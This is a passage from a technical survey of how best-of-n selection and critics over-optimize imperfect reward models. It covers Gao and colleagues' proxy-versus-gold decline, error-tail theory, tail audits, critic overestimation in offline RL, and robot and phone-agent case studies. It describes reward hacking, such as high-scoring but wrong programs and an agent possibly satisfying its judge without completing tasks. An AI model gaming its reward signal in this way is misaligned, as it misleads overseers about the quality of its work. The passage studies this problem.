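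They also examined the scores of two open reward models. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, scores from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, looked roughly normal. On random strings of tokens, a smaller model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average score by about 0.02. These results are mildly reassuring about softmax targets, but they concern the tails of the scores, and whether selection goes wrong depends on how true reward varies with the score.

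### The decline that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues ran the classic experiment on whether stronger selection can lower the true reward. Having people judge enough responses would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then sampled responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, picked the best of n by proxy score and measured the winner's gold score. This tests best-of-n at inference time, without training on the winners.

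As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy model (here $\beta$ is not a temperature). The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and disappears at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, so the decline is slow in terms of samples. A proxy that peaked at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, would lose its whole gain only at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples.

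The team chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000. The formula correctly predicted a new run with n up to 60,000, where the divergence is about 10 nats. The downward term $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxy models grew, and more comparison data also gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

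Training a policy with PPO also made the gold score rise and then fall. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and its gold score followed a different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that scored highest under a 12-million-parameter proxy changed as n grew. At n = 10 it was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score slightly above the sponge's. Gold scores for single prompts are erratic in this way, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

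The fall in the average gold score rules out the normal model above, in which the expected gold score could only rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues suspected that selection mostly finds responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They did not test this explanation. Their gold model also stood in for human judges, so the experiment leaves out any errors people make in judging responses. They measured the peaks on GPT-3-era models, and the fitted constants should not be carried over to current ones.

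### What can make the true reward fall

An imperfect proxy does not always produce Gao's curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites earlier work in which the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains which of these to expect when best-of-n selects answers at inference time. Its central formula also applies when best-of-n selects training data.

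Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at score quantile $u$. The winner's quantile has density $n u^{n-1}$, so its expected true reward is

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

As n grows, the weight moves towards $u = 1$. If $Q$ never falls as the score rises, then $V_n$ never falls either. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, $V_n$ does too, though it may fall from the start. More generally, $V_n$ can have no more turning points than $Q$. Increasing the sample size by one changes the true reward by

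$$V_{n+1} - V_n = \int_0^1 u^n (1-u)\, dQ(u).$$

The factor $u^n(1-u)$ is the probability that the first $n$ samples all fall below quantile $u$ and the next one lands above it. It peaks at $u = n/(n+1)$, so the effect of adding a 17th sample depends mostly on scores near the 94th percentile, and the effect of adding a 257th depends mostly on those near the 99.6th.

Because best-of-n depends only on ranks, capping extreme scores smoothly cannot repair it, although a cap does guarantee that the softmax target exists.

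#### The tail of the errors

When errors are independent, the shape of $Q$ near the top depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose half of all responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and the other half are bad, with a true reward of 0. A response that scores 5 is either good with an error of 4 or bad with an error of 5. The probability that it is good depends on how much more common an error of 4 is than an error of 5.

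| Distribution of the errors, each with scale 1 | Chance of being good at a score of 3 | At a score of 5 | At a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | 98.9% | 99.99% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% |

If errors are normally distributed, an error of 5 is about 90 times rarer than an error of 4, so a high score is strong evidence of quality, and a higher score is stronger evidence. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, so each extra unit of error is 2.7 times rarer, and beyond a certain point higher scores add no information about quality. Student's t has heavy tails, so an error of 10 is only 1.5 times rarer than an error of 9, and the most extreme scores are almost no evidence of quality.

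Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when the true reward is bounded and the errors are independent of it. As n grows, the average true reward of best-of-n approaches the highest possible value if the errors are normal. With Laplace errors, it levels off somewhere between the base policy's average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the base policy's average, so any gain at moderate n eventually disappears. The best n is 11 for the Student's t errors in the table, and between 22 and 24 for t errors with 5 degrees of freedom, which have lighter tails.

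They also show that the true reward never falls with n if the logarithm of the error density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors. For any other error density, some mixture of good and bad responses makes $Q$ fall somewhere.

In simulations with uniformly distributed true rewards and n up to 512, the true reward fell in every setting where the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. A more accurate reward model delayed the fall and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation between score and true reward from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and cut the subsequent loss from 0.50 to 0.30. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward was still rising at n = 512, although the theory implies it must eventually fall.

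#### Errors that vary more for bad responses

Normally distributed errors are safe only if their spread is the same at every level of quality. If scores vary more for bad responses than for good ones, the highest scores in a large pool will mostly belong to bad responses. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that as n grows, the selected response's true reward approaches whichever quality level has the most variable errors. If that level is below average, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking at random.

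In one example, correct and wrong answers are equally common. The scores of correct answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. A response that scores 2 is more likely to be correct than wrong. Above a score of about 3.5, a response is more likely to be wrong, although fewer than 1% of responses score that high.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for the n at which the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one:

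$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the scores for correct ($c$) and wrong ($w$) answers. In the example it gives about 7. If the wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1.5, it would give about 3,000. A small error in measuring the spread therefore makes a large difference to the predicted turning point, which limits the formula's use for choosing n.

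A reward model's overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. In one simulation by Gui, Shao and colleagues, true reward fell after n = 32 even though the reward model ordered 83% of pairs correctly. In another with a noisier reward model, true reward peaked at n = 4 and was below that of random selection by n = 512.

We can expect this kind of error from a reward model without assuming unusual distributions. Bad responses can go wrong in many ways, some of them rare in the training data, so the model's errors on them are plausibly more varied than its errors on good responses. This would fit Gao's suggestion that selection finds responses unlike the training data.

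### How a rare fault comes to dominate large pools

Suppose that 1% of a base policy's responses are bad but score higher than all the others. Best-of-n then selects a bad response whenever the n samples include at least one. The chance of that is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 15% at n = 16, 47% at n = 64 and 92% at n = 256.

In the table, 99% of responses follow the earlier normal example, and the remaining 1% have this fault and a true reward of −1 each.

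| n | Chance that a bad response wins | Winner's true reward without the fault | Winner's true reward with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.66 | 0.40 |
| 256 | 92% | 2.00 | −0.77 |

A developer who tested only n = 4 and n = 16 would see a sizable improvement and might reasonably try n = 64. The fault would be hard to find in a standard test of the reward model because only about 2% of random pairs contain a bad response.

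Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a general version. If two reward models have the same $Q$ except in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores, their values of $V_n$ differ by at most $1 - (1-\delta)^n$ times the range of the true reward. A fault in the top 1% of scores therefore has little effect when $n$ is small, and most of its effect appears once $n$ passes about 100. So no test on pools of a given size can guarantee that larger pools are safe.

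Selecting answers with a program that checks them can cause a similar problem, even without any ranking. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also 1% of wrong ones. If the base policy solves a problem half the time, 99% of the accepted answers are correct. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, only 9% are. Drawing more samples does not change those shares, but it raises the chance of accepting at least one answer to the hard problem from 16% at n = 16 to 51% at n = 64. Sampling more to cover hard problems can therefore add mostly wrong answers to the training set for those problems.

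### How often real reward models fail this way

Gui, Shao and colleagues looked for such declines in real pools of answers, again by selecting answers without training on them. In their first experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K, two sets of maths questions. Four open reward models scored every answer both with and without the question.

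When the reward models were given the question, accuracy never fell by a statistically clear amount, even at n = 256. The one clear drop came on MATH-500, when the reward model Tulu-3 8B was given only the answer. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at n = 256 (confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8 points). The top-scoring 1% of answers were correct less often than the average answer.

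The unfamiliar format of the answer-only test, which presented each answer as if it were the user's message, probably contributed to the reward model's failure. Two controls kept the answer in the assistant's place but either replaced the question with the words "Question omitted" or paired the answer with the wrong question. The clear decline disappeared in both, which counts against the explanation that a reward model cannot judge an answer without the question. Length bias does not explain the failure, since the top-scoring answers were shorter than the rest and less likely to contain a marked final answer. A formatting mistake in a scoring pipeline could damage selection even if the reward model works well in its usual format.

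The second experiment used public pools of 32 responses per prompt on five kinds of task, scored by 13 reward models. In six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than average. All six involved MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

Accuracy clearly rose and then fell with only one of the six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B. It peaked at n = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 points at n = 32. Three other models clearly lowered accuracy from the start, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points compared with picking at random. The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, more likely to be valid Python and more likely to include documentation.

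Declines were therefore rare, and the failing reward models were obviously flawed. They ordered only 39% to 54% of pairs correctly on these programming problems, which is about chance or worse. But pools of 32 are too small to reveal a fault confined to the top 1% of scores. The tasks also all had answers that a program could check, so the results provide little evidence about open-ended conversation, where developers depend most on reward models and have no easy way to measure true reward.

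#### A test of the top scores

Gui, Shao and colleagues propose a tail audit to detect these failures before choosing n. A developer scores a pool of responses whose correctness is known and compares the accuracy of the top-scoring responses with the pool's average accuracy. If the top-scoring responses are less accurate than average, strong selection is likely to do harm. The developer makes this comparison on half of the prompts, uses the result to decide whether to limit n, and checks the decision on the other half.

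Across the 65 combinations, they did this in both directions, giving 130 tests. Limiting n clearly helped in nine of them, eight of which involved MBPP+. Given one test where a limit helped and one where it did not, the audit rated the first as riskier 98.3% of the time. Ordinary pairwise accuracy did so 97.2% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. The audit also shows which values of n are at risk. It can in principle catch a fault that average accuracy misses, but in these data the reward models with bad top scores had poor average accuracy as well.

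The audit needs labelled responses. When the team tried to predict failures from the spread of the top scores alone, they did worse than guessing. The distribution of scores does not show whether the top-scoring responses are good, so Kwa's measurements are also less reassuring.

An audit's result also applies only to the policy that wrote the responses. On MBPP+, the eighth of programs that Eurus-RM-7B scored highest was 13.0 points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B wrote the programs, but 12.7 points less accurate than average when Claude 3 Haiku did. In the other five failing combinations, the difference also changed sign from one policy to another. A developer who trains a model on its own selected outputs changes the policy every round, so a reward model that passed the audit in the first round may fail it in the next.

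## How selection amplifies a critic's errors in multi-step tasks

When a reward model overrates a response, the error affects the policy trained on that response but not the reward model. A critic's errors can also affect the critic, because it learns partly from its own estimates. If training selects an overrated action and uses its score as a target, the error spreads to every state that leads to that action.

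### How a critic trains on its own estimates

Write $Q(s,a)$ for a critic's score for action $a$ in state $s$. Developers can train a critic by waiting until each attempt ends and fitting the total reward that followed. These totals are noisy because they depend on everything that happened afterwards. Many critics therefore use bootstrapping, in which the training target contains the critic's own estimate of the next state's value. In Q-learning, the classic method, the target is

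$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the current step, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each update towards such a target is called a backup. Repeated backups carry news of a reward at the end of a task back to the first step.

Taking the maximum is best-of-n selection on the critic's own scores, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse. With ten equally good actions and independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is again too high by about 1.54 on average. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove a lower bound on the overestimate that does not require independent errors. If the errors of $m$ equally good actions average zero and their squares average $C$, the highest estimate is too high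 by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. For ten actions with $C = 1$, the bound is one third, which is reached when nine actions are overrated by a third and the tenth is underrated by 3.

Suppose that every state in a long task has ten such actions, and that each backup adds fresh errors of the same size. At a discount of 0.9, the first target is too high by 0.9 × 1.54, or 1.39. The state before it inherits that excess and adds its own, for a total of 0.9 × (1.54 + 1.39), or 2.63. After ten backups the excess is 9.0, and it levels off at

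$$\frac{0.9 \times 1.54}{1 - 0.9} \approx 13.9.$$

At a discount of 0.99, a common setting in robotics, the limit is about 152. The excess is smaller when some actions are clearly better than others.

As with reward models, the damage comes from uneven errors rather than a uniform excess. Suppose one action leads to a familiar state worth 1, and another leads to a state with ten poorly estimated actions, all worth 0. At a discount of 0.9, the first action gets a target of 0.9 and the second gets 1.39 on average. The critic therefore ranks the worse action higher, even though the original errors concerned actions one step later. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the same effect on the states before an overrated one.

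Van Hasselt and colleagues found this harm in DQN, a Q-learning system for Atari games. Its value estimates were far above the rewards its policies earned, and in some games the scores dropped when the overestimation began. They then had one network choose the next action and another estimate its value. The estimates became more accurate and the scores improved on several games, which suggests that the overestimation had been making the policies worse.

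### Errors that recorded data cannot correct

An agent that can act in the world will eventually try an overrated action, get less reward than it estimated, and correct the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of recorded attempts, so the agent never gets this correction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that the action with the highest estimate may be one that nobody took in the recorded data.

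Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, call the result bootstrapping error. Let $\zeta_k$ be the critic's total error after $k$ rounds of training and $\delta_k$ the error in fitting the latest targets. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \leq \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

If the fitting error never exceeds $\delta$, the total error stays below $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in the long run, which is ten times $\delta$ at a discount of 0.9. Training directly reduces the fitting error only for recorded actions. The maximum can bring errors for unrecorded actions into the targets for recorded ones.

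Kumar and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a policy and a critic together, using a standard actor-critic method, on recordings of an expert policy for a simulated running robot. The resulting policy earned negative rewards, while the critic predicted enormous positive ones. Adding more recordings did not solve the problem, so ordinary overfitting was not the cause.

The effect of these errors on the policy can grow faster than the errors themselves. Kumar and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's loss of reward that multiplies estimation error by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 90 at a discount of 0.9 and 9,900 at 0.99. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a proof that, in the worst case, no offline method can avoid a loss that grows with the square of the task's length.

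Developers can remove the maximum from the targets. SARSA instead uses the critic's score for the action that the recorded attempt took next. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates a state's value from recorded actions only, and penalises estimates that are too low more than those that are too high. This brings the estimate close to the value of the best recorded actions without requiring the critic to score unrecorded ones.

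These changes protect the critic during training, but selection acts again at policy extraction, when developers use the trained critic to build a policy that favours high-scoring actions. Even if the critic scores every recorded action accurately, its errors on other actions can still affect the policy if it can choose them.

### Three ways to extract a policy from a critic

Advantage weighting trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, with exponential weights that favour those the critic scores above average. Best-of-n imitation samples several new actions for each recorded state and trains the policy to copy the one with the highest score. The third method uses the critic's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the action would raise its score. Developers train the policy to move its actions in that direction and add an imitation term that holds it near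 the data:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \text{data}}\big[Q(s, \mu_\pi(s)) + \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $\mu_\pi(s)$ is the policy's average action and $\alpha$ is the strength of the imitation term.

The methods differ in how far they can move from the recorded actions. Suppose the actions recorded in some state are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The critic's score rises by 1 for each unit increase in the action. The score is correct for actions up to 2, but any action above 2 fails.

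- Ideal advantage weighting at temperature 1 moves the average action to 1 and puts 16% of actions above 2. With finite data, it cannot favour an action larger than any in the recordings.
- The best of 16 new samples is above 2 in 31% of cases, and the best of 256 in 99.7%.
- Gradient training of a policy with a fixed standard deviation of 1 moves the average action to $1/\alpha$. That is 1 when $\alpha$ is 1, but 4 when $\alpha$ is 0.25, and only about one recorded action in 30,000 is larger than 4.

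Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared the three approaches on eight simulated environments in 15,488 training runs. They varied the amount of data separately for the critic and the policy, and used the same critics for all three approaches. The advantage-weighted and gradient methods trained a policy, while the best-of-n method selected at run time among samples from an unchanged imitation policy. The table gives scores for five of the 16 combinations of task and critic, averaged over the amounts of data.

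| Task and critic | Advantage weighting | Best-of-n at run time | Gradient with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 140 | 191 |
| Running robot, exploratory data, SARSA | 78 | 89 | 131 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, varying goals, IQL | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, fixed goal, IQL | 12 | 24 | 17 |
| Robot arm controlled from images, IQL | 23 | 14 | 20 |

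Gradient extraction matched or beat advantage weighting in 15 of the 16 combinations. The choice of extraction method often mattered more than the choice of critic. Training the critic on more data alone did little to improve advantage-weighted policies, which suggests advantage weighting left much of the critic's information unused.

Park and colleagues give three reasons. First, an advantage-weighted policy can only blend recorded actions, while gradient training can go somewhat beyond them. Second, sharp weights leave few effective samples, and the weighted policy clearly overfitted on their smallest maze dataset. Third, when each state appears only once, a flexible network can memorise every recorded action, good or bad, because every weight is positive.

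They advise developers always to use gradients with an imitation term. The evidence does not fully support this advice for settings where nobody can test a policy before deploying it, because the team tuned the imitation strength, or n, separately for every combination of task and amount of data. In the example above, the average action is 1 or 4 depending on this tuning. All their critics also avoided maximising over unrecorded actions during training, so the comparison does not show how well gradients work with a critic that has already learned errors from doing so.

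### Keeping the critic out of policy training

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that offline training should not use the critic to change the policy. If the critic overrates unfamiliar actions and moves the policy towards them, offline training collects no new experience to correct the error. The researchers trained a policy by imitation alone, froze it, and used a separately trained critic to choose the best of n actions at run time.

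On 30 simulated tasks from the benchmark OGBench, this raised the average success rate with an IQL critic to 68.5%, from 47.9% for a policy trained under the critic's guidance. Even a plain Q-learning critic reached about 61%. Part of the gain may come from tuning. The team picked n for each task from six values using the same success rates they then reported, and the best of six noisy results tends to overstate true performance (the optimizer's curse).

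They also tested fixed values of n, using IQL critics on a puzzle task and a task with two cubes.

| Success rate by number of candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, critic-trained policy | 32.0% | 63.6% | 71.6% | 64.9% | 68.9% | 66.2% |
| Puzzle, imitation policy | 0.0% | 32.0% | 64.4% | 75.6% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Two cubes, imitation policy | 5.3% | 69.3% | 77.1% | 69.3% | 68.8% | 62.4% |

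Most of the improvement on the puzzle came from selecting actions at run time, since the critic-trained policy gained almost 40 points from it too. The imitation policy's best result was 6.6 points higher than the critic-trained policy's best, which is less than the variation between training runs. On the cube task, success fell by 15 points when the number of candidates rose from 4 to 32. Lin and colleagues attribute such declines to a growing number of unfamiliar actions that the critic overrates. Freezing the policy therefore does not remove the problem, although developers can change n without retraining.

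The team also measured how far critic-trained policies had drifted, using a simulated robot that plays football. They projected actions into two dimensions and drew a region around 95% of an imitation policy's actions. About 7% of a second sample from the imitation policy fell outside the region, compared with 17% for a policy trained to maximise the critic's score and 31% for an advantage-weighted one. The 31% is surprising because advantage weighting only imitates recorded actions. However, the region covers only the imitation policy's usual actions, so an action can fall outside it and still be in the data. The advantage-weighted loss also pulls the policy towards a weighted average of recorded actions. If some recordings go left around an obstacle and others go right, their average runs into the obstacle.

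Policies trained with a critic did better than run-time selection on some tasks. On the largest maze, a policy trained with a contrastive critic, which learns to recognise the goals an action leads to, succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 49% for the best run-time selection method.

### Training on a critic's best choices with Digi-Q

All the best-of-n results above come from run-time selection. *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used best-of-n to choose training data for an agent that operates an Android phone. At each step the agent receives a screenshot and an instruction, and outputs an action such as a click at given coordinates or some text to type. A Gemini model judges whether the agent has completed the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Training used only recordings of an existing agent, with more than 1,000 attempts for each of two sets of tasks.

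They built the critic in two stages. They first fine-tuned a model that reads images and text to predict whether an action would visibly change the screen. They then froze that model and trained a small network on top of it to estimate future reward. The critic's targets were

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big].$$

The value of a state is the average score of the policy's actions there, so the targets contain no maximum. The critic also finished training before the policy changed, so the actions in its targets stayed close to the recorded ones.

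To train the new policy, Bai and colleagues sampled actions for each recorded screen from the agent that had made the recordings, and the critic scored 16 of them. They then used supervised training to make the policy imitate the highest-scoring action, but only if its estimated advantage was positive (in practice, above 0.05 for web shopping and 0.1 for general tasks). Otherwise, they skipped the screen. This threshold protects against imitating the best of 16 poor actions, but an action that the critic overrates can still pass.

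The new agent completed 58.0% of web shopping tasks and 71.2% of general ones, compared with 25.0% and 22.9% for the agent that made the recordings. The best earlier offline method, DigiRL, reached 47.6% and 59.0%. When DigiRL also practised on emulated phones, it reached 57.3% and 74.5%, so offline selection did about as well as DigiRL with fresh experience. A Gemini model judged success in both training and testing, so the results would not show whether the agent had learned to satisfy the judge without completing the task.

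The team also compared three ways of extracting a policy from the same critic on web shopping tasks.

| Policy | Success rate | KL divergence from the recorded actions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that made the recordings | 25.0% | 0 |
| Advantage weighting | 19.4% | 2.84 |
| REINFORCE | 37.5% | 7.15 |
| Imitating the best of 16 | 58.0% | 3.28 |

Best-of-n imitation achieved three times the success rate of advantage weighting while moving the policy only slightly further. However, the comparison favours best-of-n because it could choose among 16 actions for each screen, while advantage weighting and REINFORCE trained only on the recorded one. The result shows that scoring several actions helps, but not whether copying the best one is better than weighting all 16 with a softmax. Success rose steadily as the number of candidates went from 1 to 16, and the team did not report results for more than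 16.

The critic's design mattered as much as the extraction method. Without the fine-tuning stage, the critic's scores depended mainly on the screen and hardly at all on the action, and the agent reached only 31.9%. When candidate actions on the same screen have nearly equal scores, small errors in those scores decide which one is selected.

Bootstrapping helped in this case. When the critic was trained on the total reward of each attempt instead, the agent succeeded 37.5% of the time, and the critic's advantage estimates often disagreed with human judgments of which actions were useful. Noise in the totals was more harmful than bootstrapping from averaged estimates.

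### Two failures of run-time selection in 2026

#### Critics that recognise goals but misrank actions

*Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (Singh, 2026) tested contrastive critics like the one that did well on the large maze. Such a critic learns to give a state and action a high score when they are paired with a goal that the recorded attempt later reached, and a low score when they are paired with an unrelated goal. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the standard version correctly ranks actions by how likely they are to lead to a given goal.

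In the usual test, trained critics scored a real future goal above a random one in 96% to 100% of comparisons on eight OGBench tasks. But that test compares goals for a fixed action, while best-of-n compares actions for a fixed goal. A critic can correctly identify the goal from an action on either a direct route or a long detour, so the test doesn't show whether it can tell which action is better.

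Singh measured the consequences in a separate toy problem where the true value of every action is known. An agent takes one step in two dimensions and should land as close as possible to a goal. All the training actions and all the best actions lay within a small disk, but 71% of the candidates lay outside it. The table shows each critic's regret, which is how much worse its choice from 256 candidates was than the best action available.

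| Method of choosing | Regret | Choices outside the training disk |
|---|---|---|
| Value-trained critic | 0.078 | 1% |
| Random choice | 0.570 | 71% |
| Contrastive critic, scores limited to a fixed range | 0.644 | 60% |
| Standard contrastive critic | 0.978 | 94% |

As the number of candidates grew, the actions selected using the contrastive critics had higher scores but lower true values. The critic that used bootstrapping had the lowest regret. Contrastive critics do not bootstrap, so their failure came entirely from selecting among scores that had already been computed.

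Contrastive critics also misranked familiar actions. Singh sampled 64 candidate actions from an imitation policy in a simple maze and scored them with a separate group of value-trained critics. On a scale where 0 is the best candidate and 1 is an average one, the value-trained critic's choices had a regret of 0.04, the standard contrastive critic's 0.66 and the range-limited critic's 1.15. This comparison probably favors the value-trained critic, because the scoring critics were similar to it. When Singh ran the chosen actions in the simulator, the results for the value-trained and standard contrastive critics did not differ detectably, but each choice affected only one step before the same policy took over.

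#### Collapse on a robot policy that usually succeeded

*Adjoint Guidance Flow* (Kim, Jun and colleagues, 2026) used critics to improve MolmoAct2, a 5.5-billion-parameter robot policy, at run time. On simulated household tasks, the policy alone succeeded 75.0% of the time. When a critic chose the best of four candidate movements at every decision, success fell to 4.3%. Three ways of nudging the policy's movements along the same critic's gradient gave success rates of 76.0% to 76.2%.

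More candidates made the collapse worse. In one group of tasks, success fell from 10.4% with four candidates to 2.0% with eight and 0.6% with 16, while the gap between the winner's score and the average candidate's score rose from 0.22 to 0.45. The team checked that they had not reversed the ranking by mistake. They concluded that selection was picking rare movements that the critic scored too high, while gradient guidance made small corrections that kept movements within the range where the critic was reliable.

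In scenes without visual changes, the policy succeeded 97.2% of the time on its own and 8.2% with best-of-four selection. Rare disastrous movements alone cannot explain a fall this large. If an attempt failed only when it included a disastrous movement, and the critic picked one whenever any of the four candidates was disastrous, the success rate would still be about $0.972^4$, or 89%. More likely, the critic consistently picked movements that do little harm when made once, because the policy recovers afterwards. Picking such movements at every decision would leave the policy no chance to recover.

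The gradient result is also weaker evidence than the contrast suggests. Guidance improved success by only about one point, and the team tuned its strength for each group of tasks. A method that barely changes the policy can avoid a large drop in success even with a poor critic. On a physical robot, one version raised success from 66.7% to 84.0% over 75 attempts, but the team did not test best-of-n on it.

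Best-of-n changed success by only −0.4 to +1.6 points on the other two robot policies that Kim and colleagues tested. The collapse therefore depended on the particular policy and its critics, not on run-time selection alone.

### How far unfamiliar actions explain the failures

In both cases, the critic was reliable only near its training data, but selection favoured high scores even away from that data. Neither failure involved a maximum in the critic's targets. Kim and colleagues trained their critics on the next action the policy had taken, and even lowered scores when an ensemble of ten critics disagreed.

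The evidence that unfamiliar actions were the cause is strongest in Singh's toy problem, where the standard contrastive critic chose actions outside the training disk more often than chance. The maze results show that unfamiliar actions are not the only cause, since the candidates there resembled the training data. For MolmoAct2, the explanation remains a hypothesis because the team did not measure how unusual the selected movements were, and every candidate came from the same policy that produced the critic's training data.

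The same was true of Digi-Q, which succeeded with four times as many candidates. Its actions were short commands, whereas MolmoAct2's candidates were sequences of ten continuous movements, which can differ from a critic's training data in far more ways. Digi-Q also rejected the top-scoring candidate when its advantage was low, and it used selection to create training data. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time.

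Kim and colleagues trained some policies with their critics' gradients. This improved the smaller policy, SmolVLA, by 5 to 7 points on three of four groups of tasks, but reduced MolmoAct2's average success from 75.0% to about 56%. They suggest that a model as large as MolmoAct2 needs more stabilisation than they could provide with the same training time, so the critic's errors may not have caused the drop.

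## What a model learns from selected data, in one round and over many

When developers train a policy on selected examples, a scoring error can change how the policy behaves on unseen prompts. This depends largely on whether the error recurs across prompts.

### Errors that average out and errors that form a pattern

Suppose a reward model overrates one answer about tax because of an odd phrase, and one recipe because of the order of its ingredients. Best-of-n may put both into the training set, but the two mistakes have nothing in common, so the policy learns little from them that applies to new prompts. If the reward model also gives a small bonus to any answer that ends with a list of tips, the selected answers on every topic will end this way slightly more often than the other samples, and the combined updates from thousands of prompts will push the policy toward adding such lists.

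In the earlier example with normal errors, the best of 16 samples had an average proxy score of 2.50, half of it error. When a score is the sum of independent normal components, each contributes to a high score in proportion to its variance. If a trait shared across prompts supplies a fifth of the error variance, that trait contributes 0.25 to the winners' average score, and errors specific to single responses contribute 1.00. On new prompts, a policy that learns only general patterns can reproduce the 0.25 but not the 1.00, so its samples will score about one point lower than its training data even if it has learned everything that made the winners good.

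The accidental errors still displace better examples. Without them, the winners' true reward would have averaged 1.61 instead of 1.25. A model trained for many passes on a small dataset can also memorise these errors, though mainly for the prompts on which they occurred.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested the effect of shared errors directly. They used reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers, so their policy learned from rejected answers as well as accepted ones. The task was 64 single-digit multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, small enough to compute the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. They varied how many problems shared an accepted wrong answer while keeping the number of checker errors constant.

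Before training, the accepted wrong answer made up 12.8% of the probability that the model gave to accepted answers. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5%, and final accuracy was 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0% after training and accuracy was 84.0%. The share ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs with a fully shared error, and the median was below the starting level. At a learning rate three times higher, all ten runs amplified the shared error, by 60 percentage points on average, while training still suppressed errors specific to one problem. With GRPO, the share fell by 10 points for separate errors and rose by 66 for a fully shared one.

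This happens because all the problems share one set of parameters. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training makes the same error more likely on all of them, and if the checker rejects it, training makes the error less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing the error no longer mattered.

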